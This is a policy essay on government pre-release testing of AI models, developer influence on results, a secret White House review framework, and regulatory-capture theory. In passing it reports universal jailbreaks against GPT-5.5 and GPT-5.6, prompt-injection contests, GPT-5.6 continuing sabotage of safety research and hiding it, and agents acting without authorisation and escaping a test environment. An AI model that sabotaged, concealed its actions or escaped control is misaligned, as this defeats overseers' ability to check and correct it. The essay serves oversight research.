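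The repairs make this estimate harder. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that testers found vulnerabilities and OpenAI fixed them, which leaves it unclear how hard it is to find new ones. The seven patched attacks that UK AISI found could be nearly all that exist or only the first of many. It would help to know how many hours each new attack took to find and whether that number rose from round to round. OpenAI's remark that later attacks needed sophisticated techniques suggests that they became harder to find, but it included no numbers.

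OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent before this work was finished. In its launch-day system card, OpenAI wrote that it had patched the seven attacks and would share the updated system with the testers for further tests. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group had already judged the safeguards sufficient for release, using government findings as part of its evidence.

This is not improper, since the tests were voluntary and UK AISI doesn't certify systems as safe. But customers or politicians who hear that two governments tested a product may assume that those governments approved it. OpenAI encourages that assumption by writing in its post that such partnerships "strengthen confidence in the security of our systems". The tests do justify more confidence than before, since the agent has fewer known flaws, but how much confidence to place in it depends on the flaws nobody has found.

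A government could help a company's engineers and also test their product, using separate teams or doing the two jobs at separate times. For example, one group might work with the engineers for three months, and another might then test the finished product with attacks the engineers had never seen. Nothing in the 2025 accounts indicates that either institute did this for ChatGPT Agent.

### Tests reported in 2026 system cards

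The system card for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows the difference between repair and judgement much more clearly. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak that drew prohibited content from the model on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had provided. The jailbreak, which took expert testers six hours to develop, also worked when the model acted as an agent over many steps.

OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave UK AISI had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify whether the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that in other outside testing, the final configuration blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks.

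The testing worked fairly well as a way to improve the safeguards, since testers found a serious weakness and OpenAI responded before launch. But it was an incomplete basis for deciding on release. UK AISI's last clear result was a total failure of the safeguards, and it had no valid test of what customers would get. The configuration problem may well have been an honest mistake, but a rule requiring a successful retest before release would have forced OpenAI to fix it and wait.

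The same system card covers tests of how well GPT-5.5 could hack. OpenAI gave both institutes a version close to the launch model and another that refused fewer requests. UK AISI used its own tasks, including a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The agent completed all 32 steps of the attack in one of ten attempts, which earlier OpenAI models had never done, but it failed on a simulated industrial control system. UK AISI judged that the agent might be able to attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help, once inside. CAISI's experts probed the agent by hand and found only a marginal improvement over an earlier model.

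Here OpenAI chose the versions and UK AISI controlled the set-up, so OpenAI had less influence on this result than on the safeguard test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes UK AISI's own public report, which includes both the jailbreak and the institute's failure to verify the repair. Outsiders can compare that report with OpenAI's account, and the two match on these points. A developer also has less to gain from leaving out bad news if it knows the institute will publish its own report.

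By the time of GPT-5.6, in July 2026, it was no longer unusual to find a jailbreak before launch. According to the security vendor Penligent, which summarised the system card, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the ones it learned about, and UK AISI expected further testing to uncover similar methods. Someone deciding on a release would need such a forecast of remaining flaws, though it evidently didn't stop the release of GPT-5.6.

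UK AISI also tested whether GPT-5.6, working as an AI research agent, would sabotage AI safety research. OpenAI reports in the system card that the institute found no confirmed sabotage when it gave the agent ordinary research tasks. When testers placed the agent partway through an act of sabotage, it actively continued in about 1% of runs, and in roughly three quarters of those it hid this from the user. UK AISI warned that it had covered few scenarios and that the model sometimes realised it was being tested. Comparison with older models was also difficult because the institute could read GPT-5.6's full reasoning but did not have the same access to theirs.

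### Competitions that developers and governments pay for together

In March and April 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a month-long public red-teaming contest in which participants attacked AI agents. UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 in prizes, according to Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*. Experts from the British and American institutes calibrated the automatic judges and ruled on appeals.

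*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 62,000 successes. The organisers hid the models' names, and contestants who tried to identify them risked disqualification. Outsiders wrote the attacks, and government experts settled disputed scores. Developers helped pay for the contest, but these arrangements would have made it hard for a sponsor to steer the results towards its own model.

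Developers had a larger role in Gray Swan's later contest, in which members of the public hijacked all 13 models, because several developers helped to design it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon also worked on the contest's 41 scenarios. UK AISI and AI developers sponsored the contest. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and both institutes co-wrote the paper, and CAISI contributed to the method of analysis, according to NIST.

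Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the lowest rate, and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest. The paper has no author from Google, but differences in how the companies train their models are a likelier cause of the gap than favouritism, which doesn't fit the other results. Amazon helped to design the scenarios, yet when the researchers tried a selection of successful attacks on every model, 51% worked on Amazon's Nova 1 Premier, compared with 45% on Gemini. Grok 4 was among the more robust models, though the paper doesn't list its maker, xAI, as a design partner.

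The definition of success had a bigger effect than these rankings suggest. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply met certain criteria, which always included leaving no sign of the attack. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the criteria in about half of those cases. When Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action, its reply met the criteria only about a quarter of the time. These figures imply that Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts, four times its published attack success rate.

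The rule makes sense because users usually see only the final reply, so a hijacking that leaves no trace there is especially dangerous. The paper doesn't attribute the rule to any developer, and Gemini would have done much worse than Opus without it. But a customer who took "0.5%" to be how often the agent might send money to a thief would be wrong. The researchers warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use. Contestants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, which made their attacks easier than most real ones.

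The organisers give each participating developer the successful attacks on its own models and on open models, and give both institutes the full data. The public gets the testing software and 95 attacks on a Chinese open model, none of which worked on any closed model. Keeping working attacks private protects users, but it also prevents outside researchers from fully rechecking the ranking themselves. Gray Swan offers to run the full benchmark for them on request.

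### Which tests become public

Companies choose which tests to describe in their posts, and they will more readily write about a flaw they fixed in a day than one they took six months to fix or chose not to fix. OpenAI gives the repair time for CAISI's two flaws but for none of UK AISI's dozen or more reports, so one business day may not be typical. In their September 2025 posts, neither company mentions rejecting a recommendation or delaying a launch because of a government finding. This may be because no such cases occurred or because the companies left them out.

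The posts therefore don't show how often joint tests find serious flaws, or how often developers fix them. They also don't show whether developers' involvement makes results more favourable, because they include no results from a separate team testing the same version. They do show that developers gave government testers unusual access and that the testers found real weaknesses. The later reports on GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 also count against the view that companies publish only flattering results.

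A developer can also prevent a report by declining the test. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that in September 2026 Anthropic did not let UK AISI test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few weeks earlier, the institute had reported that agents, most of them running the previous Mythos model, had taken unauthorised actions during one of its cyber tests.

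The timing looks bad, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was avoiding another embarrassing result. The company had paused some outside cyber tests after the incident, and only selected American organisations could use Mythos 5.1. But the previous model was under a similar restriction when UK AISI tested it, and Ticong found no explanation for the difference.

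## What has been published and what has been withheld

According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including evaluations of advanced models that developers had not yet released. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations were public.

At least five of the centre's evaluations of named models are public. CAISI published two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in September 2025 and on 1 May 2026. A letter released by Senator Budd's office (2026) cites both. The other three cover American models and date from before the centre took the name CAISI. In late 2024 the centre and its British counterpart reported on pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and in January 2025 NIST published the hijacking test, which used the same Anthropic model.

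Five out of 40 is only a rough guide to the share of evaluations that became public, since there may be other published ones. NIST gave the figure of 40 while describing its agreements with developers. DeepSeek's models are open, so CAISI could test them without an agreement, and the 40 may not include those tests. NIST also didn't say what counts as one evaluation, so tests of three versions of one model for two dangers could count as one or six.

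Both reports that can be traced to the centre under the name CAISI are about Chinese models. American models appear in them mainly for comparison. Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for showing publicly how leading Chinese models compare with American ones, and for helping businesses avoid "unsafe Chinese platforms". The main exception is a hijacking contest that ranked several American companies' models. CAISI helped to analyse the contest, but Gray Swan, a security company, ran it.

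The difference could have an innocent explanation, or it could reflect a wish to protect American companies from embarrassment. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the centre's jobs include giving American companies feedback on their models under voluntary agreements and evaluating foreign models. Feedback goes to the company, while an assessment of a foreign model is most useful if people can read it. CAISI also owed DeepSeek no confidentiality. But an agency trying to protect American companies would have published much the same reports, so the list of published reports isn't enough to establish the motive.

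### What a system card can tell a reader

Most of what the public knows about CAISI's tests of recent American models comes from the developers' system cards and blog posts. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent reports in its system card only that government experts tested the agent's resistance to fraudulent invoices and that the company fixed the problems they found. A customer would not learn whether the testers had two days or six weeks, whether they tried attachments, how many emails fooled the agent, or whether anyone attacked it again after the fixes.

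OpenAI's cards contain much more than that. The GPT-5.5 card reported the configuration problem that spoiled UK AISI's retest. Unfavorable disclosures like this are fairly good evidence because a developer has little reason to invent them, but favorable ones need more support.

UK AISI published its own report on GPT-5.5, so readers could find support for its findings there. For CAISI's finding that the model was only marginally better at hacking than an earlier one, they had to rely on OpenAI's summary. UK AISI seems to have been more impressed, and CAISI could have explained in a report whether the two assessments differed because of the method, the version of the model or the time available.

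A developer normally writes a card for a model's launch, so the card leaves out anything testers find later. CAISI's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent came after the launch, and OpenAI described it in a blog post two months after publishing the card. A model that is never released may never get a card, so the public may learn nothing about some of the unreleased models that CAISI tested.

A government tester can correct a card that misquotes it, but only if officials let it publish.

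### The halt to CAISI's reports

On 9 June 2026 Amrith Ramkumar reported in The Wall Street Journal that the White House had restricted CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* (2026), which retells the Journal's story, administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out Trump's executive order. The Journal's unnamed sources identified Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing results inside the government.

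The Journal linked the decision to growing concern that people could use advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Its sources also described a dispute over authority, in which some officials thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A wish to control the new scheme could explain the halt just as well as fear of hackers.

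There is little sign that developers asked for the halt. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI only a week earlier, though a company can want CAISI to have more funding without wanting it to publish more. The halt also reportedly covered all of CAISI's model reviews, including reviews of Chinese models, which American developers had good reason to welcome. If officials had meant to spare American companies, they could have stopped only the reports on American models.

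Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and accepted that some findings might have to stay secret. But he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and the companies that build models and benchmarks. ABC News reported that by August Congress was asking why the reports had stopped.

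The halt began as a pause while agencies implemented the order. Its 60-day deadline for the benchmark and the framework passed on 1 August, and ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing its research. The White House did not respond to the outlet's specific questions about the centre. Leadership turnover may be part of the reason for the halt. The centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

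### The framework stays private

The White House decided in August to keep the framework private, and it had some legal room to do so. As Axios pointed out, the order classifies the benchmarking process but doesn't require the framework to be published. An unnamed official told Axios on 3 August that officials wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified, which suggests the framework was unclassified at the time.

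Allied governments, like the smaller companies, were left uncertain about the framework. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a "trusted partner". The European Union declined to comment and Britain didn't reply. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

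Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, tried to get the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and allows agencies to refuse only under its exemptions. On 7 August it sent requests to the National Cyber Director's office, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau. It asked for the text of the framework, the companies taking part and the legal authority for the scheme. It also asked for the same information about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and companies share information on software flaws.

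The group wanted quick answers because new models were already going through the review. The National Cyber Director's office replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). The science office told the group to resubmit its request by other means. The Treasury and the export-control bureau did not acknowledge the group's requests within ten days.

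On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four. Its *Complaint* (2026) seeks records of how the review works, who takes part and how officials choose trusted partners. The group stressed that it was not asking for the classified benchmark or the threshold for a covered model. It asked the court to order the release of all non-exempt records by the end of the month.

The science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that almost all of them were blacked out. The pages did show that Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

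On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four items: the framework's text, the terms given to companies in GOLD EAGLE, the documents identifying trusted partners, and the legal authority for both schemes. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides struck an agreement that month and that the government then declined to produce key documents despite it. That wording may be a little harsh, since agreements in such cases often commit an agency to search for records and answer by a certain date while leaving it free to claim exemptions.

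The answer came on 30 October. The government had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and withheld every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It also maintained that it could not reasonably separate out any part for release. Its index describes three kinds of record:

| Record | Length | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
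| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged government communications |
| Draft executive order dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | Privileged government communications |
| 28 messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access, 25 June to 17 September | 46 pages | National security; the same cybersecurity law; confidential commercial information |

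The national-security exemption is the hardest to reconcile with earlier official statements. It applies only to properly classified information, and in August an official implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain a few classified passages about the benchmark, but those would not normally justify withholding all seven pages.

The claim of privilege is also stronger for the draft order than for the framework. Government lawyers' advice on a draft is a standard example of what the exemption protects, while the framework was apparently finished and officials had already presented it to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had filed his own request in August and argued that the agencies involved had no executive privilege to claim. Privilege for communications with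 the president might still cover the framework. Bot Mutiny found no ruling on any of these claims as of 6 November.

The index lists messages about trusted partners starting five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were approving early access before they had finished the rules. The government says it withheld the messages because the partners' names come from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office. If the developers supplied those lists, as seems likely, at least some organisations get early access to strengthen their defences because they are already a developer's customers. This may be a practical way to find hospitals and banks that can use the model, but it gives developers more say over who gets it first.

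### Who is withholding what

The government decided to keep the framework private. Secrecy may suit the larger companies, but nobody has reported that they asked for it. According to the Journal's sources, officials also halted CAISI's reports.

Companies' interests are more directly involved in the decision to withhold the names of trusted partners, because the exemption for confidential commercial information exists to protect the businesses that submit it. But the government may have claimed the exemption on its own initiative, and it isn't known whether any developer was asked about releasing the names or objected to it.

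The evaluations that CAISI completed before June and never published are even harder to explain. CAISI may have chosen to keep them private, a developer may have had a contractual right to insist on it, or the two may have agreed that a private report was enough. Outsiders can't tell which, because NIST has not published the nondisclosure terms of its agreements. They also can't tell why a system card leaves something out. The developer may have preferred not to mention a bad result, or officials may have told it to omit a sensitive detail about hacking.

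Developers have a motive to withhold information. The law firm Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* calls the order's confidentiality and intellectual-property protections "critical" for developers that want to keep their models from spreading further, including through requests for public disclosure. A company could use the same protections to hide a bad result from the public, and an official could use them to hide a weak test they had approved.

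### Reasons for secrecy

Some test results are dangerous to publish, sometimes even after the developer fixes the flaw, because an attack that no longer works on one company's agent may still work on another's. Many attacks in Gray Swan's contest worked on more than one company's agent.

The case for classifying the hacking benchmark is also strong. If developers knew the tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them and stay below the threshold. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which weaknesses the NSA knows about. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that even Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, which favours rapid innovation, acknowledged that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark.

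Trade secrets are a more limited reason for withholding information. A tester who has seen a company's scaffold, filters and list of known weaknesses shouldn't publish them. But the tester can still report how often an attack succeeded without explaining how the product works, as UK AISI did in its report on GPT-5.5.

Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, though this is difficult to test. Developers volunteer models with the safeguards removed, and they might stop if any test could lead to bad publicity. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI soon after the institute's unflattering report, which is at least consistent with this argument. However, OpenAI gave UK AISI GPT-5.6 a few months after the institute published unfavourable findings about GPT-5.5, so publication may reduce a government's access but evidently doesn't end it entirely.

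Defenders of the secret framework have also pointed out that the document is still changing, according to the Daily Signal, but a changing document can be published with a date and a version number.

### The critics

The objections come from people who disagree about much else in AI policy. Chilson said there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called the decision disappointing because the framework shapes access to the most advanced models. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Budd wanted CAISI's research published but did not ask for the framework.

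Protect Democracy's main worry is favouritism. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group accuses the administration of having used regulation to set companies against one another and of having retaliated against AI companies that limited the use of their technology. Rivals would struggle to prove favouritism under rules they can't read, and the group has not shown that any has occurred under the framework.

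It also describes more ordinary problems. California's legislature was about to vote on AI standards that its members had drafted without seeing the federal framework. Independent testers couldn't know whether the review covers agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July before they broke into Hugging Face. The testers might therefore duplicate the government's work or leave a gap.

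The strongest reasons for secrecy apply to attack details and the hacking benchmark, neither of which Protect Democracy requested. It did request the names of trusted partners, and publishing those would show hackers which organisations hold an unreleased model. But that risk isn't a reason to withhold the criteria for choosing partners or the rest of the seven-page procedure.

### Publishing part of a result

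Testers can delay publication until the developer has repaired the product. This is common practice in software security, and CAISI and OpenAI roughly followed it with ChatGPT Agent. The agency should set the deadline, because otherwise a developer can keep a bad result private indefinitely by delaying the repair.

Detailed disclosure can be fairly quick even when the subject is sensitive. Protect Democracy cites the aftermath of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report within about six weeks. In the same period, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had invited in, published their own analysis, based on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. Because the attack was already public, OpenAI had more to gain from openness than a company whose flaw is not publicly known.

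A redacted summary would be enough for many readers. For the invoice agent, a government institute could publish the version it tested, the time it had, the number of attempts, the success rate and whether it tested the repair, while withholding the emails and the scaffold. A redacted document can contain very little when the agency alone decides what to remove, as the 132 mostly blank pages from the science office show. If both sides agreed before the test on which facts the institute would publish, it would be harder for either to remove an awkward result.

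The least demanding option is a public notice that a test took place, listing the model, the date, the agency, the danger tested for and who asked for the result to stay private. This would not help fraudsters, and outsiders could finally count how many results are missing and how many of those a developer had asked to withhold. Companies would reasonably object to a notice that revealed an unannounced product, but the agency could wait until the product's release and publish only a total for models that never go on sale.

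## Why developer involvement could bias a test, in theory

Economists and lawyers developed most theories of capture by studying railways, oil, pollution and banks. The theories describe several ways a developer's interest could affect a test result. Each depends on conditions that only some AI tests meet.

### Few winners and many losers

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually acquired by the regulated industry and is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". One of his examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, or about $25 a person. Hardly anyone would study oil policy to save $25, but the refiners had a strong reason to lobby for the quota, and a politician who refused them would make determined enemies and win few votes.

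An AI developer similarly has much more at stake in a test than any one customer does. The maker of the invoice agent could gain millions if the testers decide that forwarding a login code doesn't count as harm. No single customer would gain enough from the opposite decision to spend a week arguing for it, so the developer is likely to be the only outsider who takes part.

This reasoning assumes that the losers are scattered. Stigler found that losers fight back when they are organised. In the early 1930s, American railways wanted tight weight limits on the trucks that were taking their short-haul freight, but states where farmers owned many trucks allowed heavier ones. If banks had to refund victims of invoice fraud, they could similarly resist developers' efforts to weaken a test of payment agents. It is harder to think of a group that would do this for a test involving biological weapons,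 where the harm could fall on anyone.

Stigler's evidence was modest. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and architects, and he conceded that those results were not robust. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the first of five main weaknesses in Stigler's article. His theory also concerns laws that industries obtain with votes and campaign money. It explains why a developer would try harder than anyone else to influence a test, but not why a tester who wants neither votes nor money would yield to that influence.

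### An agency that can keep quiet

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) models a monopoly whose technology is either efficient or inefficient. The firm knows which it has. Congress pays the firm's costs but doesn't know, so it relies on an agency with the time and expertise to investigate. The agency doesn't always find proof. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and tell Congress it found nothing. If the agency hides proof that the firm is efficient, the firm benefits because Congress pays it more than it needs.

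Laffont and Tirole list inducements other than bribes that a firm can offer officials, including the hope of a later job, personal friendship and not criticising the agency's management in public.

In an AI test, the institute takes the agency's place, and ministers, Congress or the public take the place of Congress in the theory. Suppose the institute discovers that malicious attachments fool the invoice agent. Reporting that they don't would be risky, since a fraudster might soon prove otherwise. Reporting that the attachment tests were inconclusive, or leaving them out, would be much safer. If this theory is right, bias will mostly produce missing or vague results, and rarely false ones. The mechanism also requires that nobody else can check the results, which is roughly the case before release, when the developer controls access to the model.

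Laffont and Tirole's remedy is to reduce what the firm can gain from the agency's silence. In their model, Congress does this by letting the firm keep less of any savings it makes, though the firm then has less reason to cut its costs. AI testing has a similar trade-off. If one bad result can keep a model off the market, as developers may fear after the export controls on Anthropic's models, a developer has much to gain from privately influencing the testers. If a bad result leads only to a second test, the developer has less to gain from influencing them, but also less reason to make the product safe before the first test.

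### Burying the testers in detail

Officials who want to resist a company can still lose control of a decision if the company sends them more material than they can check. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, calls this "information capture" and traces it to the way American agencies write rules. Agencies must by law consider every comment they receive, and they can't limit comments the way courts limit the length of legal briefs, so a company can keep sending data, memoranda and technical objections. Public-interest groups run out of money to read it all and drop out, leaving the agency with one well-informed side that can also threaten to sue. According to Wagner, this can happen even if the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

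Wagner's main examples are pollution rules, and she expects the problem wherever technical questions dominate, as they do in agent testing. But a voluntary test isn't a rule, so the testers have no similar duty to answer every objection and less reason to fear a lawsuit.

The testers have deadlines, though. Suppose the invoice agent fails 60 test cases and its maker disputes all 60, attaching logs for each. If each objection takes two hours to check, one person would need 120 hours, or three working weeks, and the launch is ten days away. The testers will probably concede some objections they haven't properly examined. Those concessions would raise the agent's score, and nobody will have sent objections to the cases it passed, which could lower it.

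Wagner's general remedy is to make participants filter what they submit. For a joint test, the institute could limit how many objections the developer can raise, or check one randomly chosen pass for every failure it disputes.

### Shared outlook and status

Testers may also come to see the product as its makers do. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, describes how this could happen to bank regulators, who are more likely to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

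The evidence for this comes partly from psychology experiments. The Swiss army assigned trainee officers to platoons at random, and the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than others. In another experiment, researchers labelled some participants "stars", supposedly for doing well on a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the stars more money. These experiments show that arbitrary groups and labels can affect behaviour, but not how strongly they influence a regulator who has rules, colleagues and weeks to think.

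Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff setting up a new consumer-protection agency. An executive introduced himself to someone he thought was one of the visitors. "No, I'm one of you," the person replied, and explained that they worked for the bank's existing regulator.

Cultural capture matters most when the industry's position is reasonable. Friendship would not persuade a tester that a stolen payment is harmless, but testers must use judgement to decide whether to count an attack that the bank's own checks would have stopped. A tester may find the argument against counting it more convincing from an engineer she admires and talks to every day. The frequent contact that helped UK AISI and CAISI find flaws in 2025 is also the kind Kwak worries about.

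Identity can also bias testers against developers. Kwak notes that people who choose to work for the Environmental Protection Agency probably hold strong views about protecting the environment. An institute that recruits people worried about AI might similarly be inclined to find danger.

Kwak admits that cultural capture will usually be impossible to prove, because people always have several reasons for what they believe. He conceded this to his critics again two years later in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016), but he still thinks it would be a mistake to guard only against bribery and close variants of it. This is a fair argument for easy precautions, such as rotating testers between developers, but it is not evidence that any particular test was too lenient.

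### Being invited back

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for the next test has a reason to soften its current report. Suppose an institute hopes to test ten more models from the maker of the invoice agent. A blunt report would cut its chance of getting each one from 90% to 60%, so it could expect to lose three tests. If those three tests would probably uncover serious flaws, a conscientious director might decide that softening one paragraph is better for the public. But the director would then have the same reason to soften the next report.

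The nearest precedent in Kwak's account is the Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks. It seems to have courted fee-paying "customers" by promising lax regulation, and it let one bank, IndyMac, backdate a capital injection to look healthier than it was. AI developers can withdraw the access an AI institute wants, much as savings banks could withdraw the fees the thrift office wanted.

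The threat of refused access can bias a test only if refusing does the developer little harm and the evaluator has no other way to test the system. Testers don't need permission to test an open model, and they can test a closed one after release as ordinary customers, though with less access. In the United States, political pressure has made refusing riskier for developers. UK AISI has less protection because its government has less power over American companies. The mixed reactions of OpenAI and Anthropic to UK AISI's unwelcome reports don't show how strong the temptation to soften findings is, because in those cases the institute did publish. If an evaluator softened a finding to avoid a refusal, outsiders would see neither the refusal nor the original wording.

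### Selective disclosure

A developer that can't influence a test may still be able to influence which results people see. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that this should be difficult if everyone knows the firm has a result, disclosing it is free and nobody can fake it.

Suppose a government institute gives each model a safety score, every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and the developer may block publication. If developers blocked all scores below 50, the public would assume that a blocked score was about 25. A developer that scored 49 would therefore do better to publish. The public would then assume slightly lower scores for those still blocked, so a developer that scored 48 would publish too. This continues down to zero, so nobody gains from hiding a result.

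The argument fails if the public doesn't know whether a test took place. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. A silent manager may be hiding a bad forecast or may have no forecast. Likewise, if a developer with poor scores stays silent, the public can't tell it from a developer whose model nobody tested.

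To find out how many can hide, call *p* the probability, in the public's eyes, that a test took place, and *c* the score below which developers stay silent. Silence can then mean two things:

- There was no test. This has probability 1 − *p*, and the public's best guess at the model's score is the average, 50.
- There was a test, and the score was below *c*. This has probability *p* × *c*/100, and the best guess is *c*/2.

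The public's overall estimate for a silent developer is the average of the two guesses, weighted by their probabilities:

[50(1 − *p*) + (*c*/2)(*pc*/100)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pc*/100]

A developer that scored exactly *c* gains nothing either way, because the public would think the same of it whether it published or not. The estimate must therefore equal *c*. Setting the two equal and multiplying out gives

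*pc*² + 200(1 − *p*)*c* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 0

and the positive solution is

*c* = 100√(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*)).

The table gives the results for 100 models, assuming the public is right about how many of them the institute tests.

| Probability of a test | Scores that stay hidden | Models with a hidden score | Models never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below about 41 | 21 | 50 |
| 0.75 | Below about 33 | 25 | 25 |
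| 0.9 | Below about 24 | 22 | 10 |
| 0.99 | Below about 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | None | 0 | 0 |

Testing more models can increase the number of hidden results. When the institute goes from testing half of all models to three quarters, the number rises from 21 to 25, because the extra tests produce more bad scores and plenty of models are still untested, so a missing score doesn't stand out. Even when the institute tests 99% of models, the very worst scores, which people most need to see, stay hidden.

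A public register of tests would help, even without scores, because it would show whether each model had been tested. If the register shows that the institute tested the invoice agent in March and its maker publishes nothing, customers can assume the score was very low. The maker then has a reason to publish even a score of 15.

A list of who tested what has to be complete. Ebert and Schneider (2017) studied firms that are unsure whether investors know they have information, and found "no simple answer" to whether better-informed investors lead to more disclosure. A few leaks may therefore do much less good than a full list.

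A register would also be less useful if developers had legitimate reasons to stay silent. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* presents Dye's model alongside Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which disclosure is costly. If a developer might be withholding a decent score for security reasons, the public can't treat its silence as proof of a bad one.

Developers can also decline a test, which the example ignores by treating testing as a matter of chance. A company that suspects its agent is weak might prefer to stay off the register, so that people assume the agent is as good as the average untested one. Listing the tests that developers declined would make this harder.

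### The case for cooperation

These theories do not imply that testers should avoid working with developers. The joint tests of 2025 suggest that a developer knows its own product best, gives deeper access to testers it trusts, and can repair flaws quickly. An institute that refused all such help might avoid the developer's influence but miss the most dangerous attack.

Reiss (2012) similarly argues that, in regulation generally, industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that whether a close relationship serves the public in a given case is an empirical question. She would rather scholars investigate when it does than give agencies disparaging labels.

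*Tripartism* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1991) explains why it is so hard for a regulator to get a firm's help without risking capture or corruption. It treats regulation as a repeated game in which the firm can honour the spirit of the rules or evade them, and the agency can be reasonable or punish every technical violation. Both do best over time if they cooperate. Cooperation grows when the same people meet repeatedly and have some discretion, but so do capture and corruption. The usual precautions, such as rotating staff and limiting their discretion, therefore also make cooperation harder.

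They conclude that some capture is desirable. In their model, an agency that gives some weight to the firm's interests is less tempted to turn on a cooperating firm, which can leave both better off. But the agency is also less inclined to retaliate if the firm cheats. A testing institute that cares about a developer's interests would be less likely to betray a confidence, so the developer could safely tell it more. But it might also let the matter drop if the developer handed over the wrong version of the model.

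Their remedy is to keep the close relationship but include public-interest groups in it, with powers of their own. In a test of the invoice agent, a consumer group could see the original plan, every change the developer asked for and the final scoring, but it wouldn't need to see the working fraud emails.

The group wouldn't have to attend everything. In the early 1980s, Australia's federation of consumer organisations had the resources to sit on only about 50 product-standards committees. It turned down other seats "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes. The standards body knew the federation might turn up later and make trouble, so it had a reason to behave well in the meantime.

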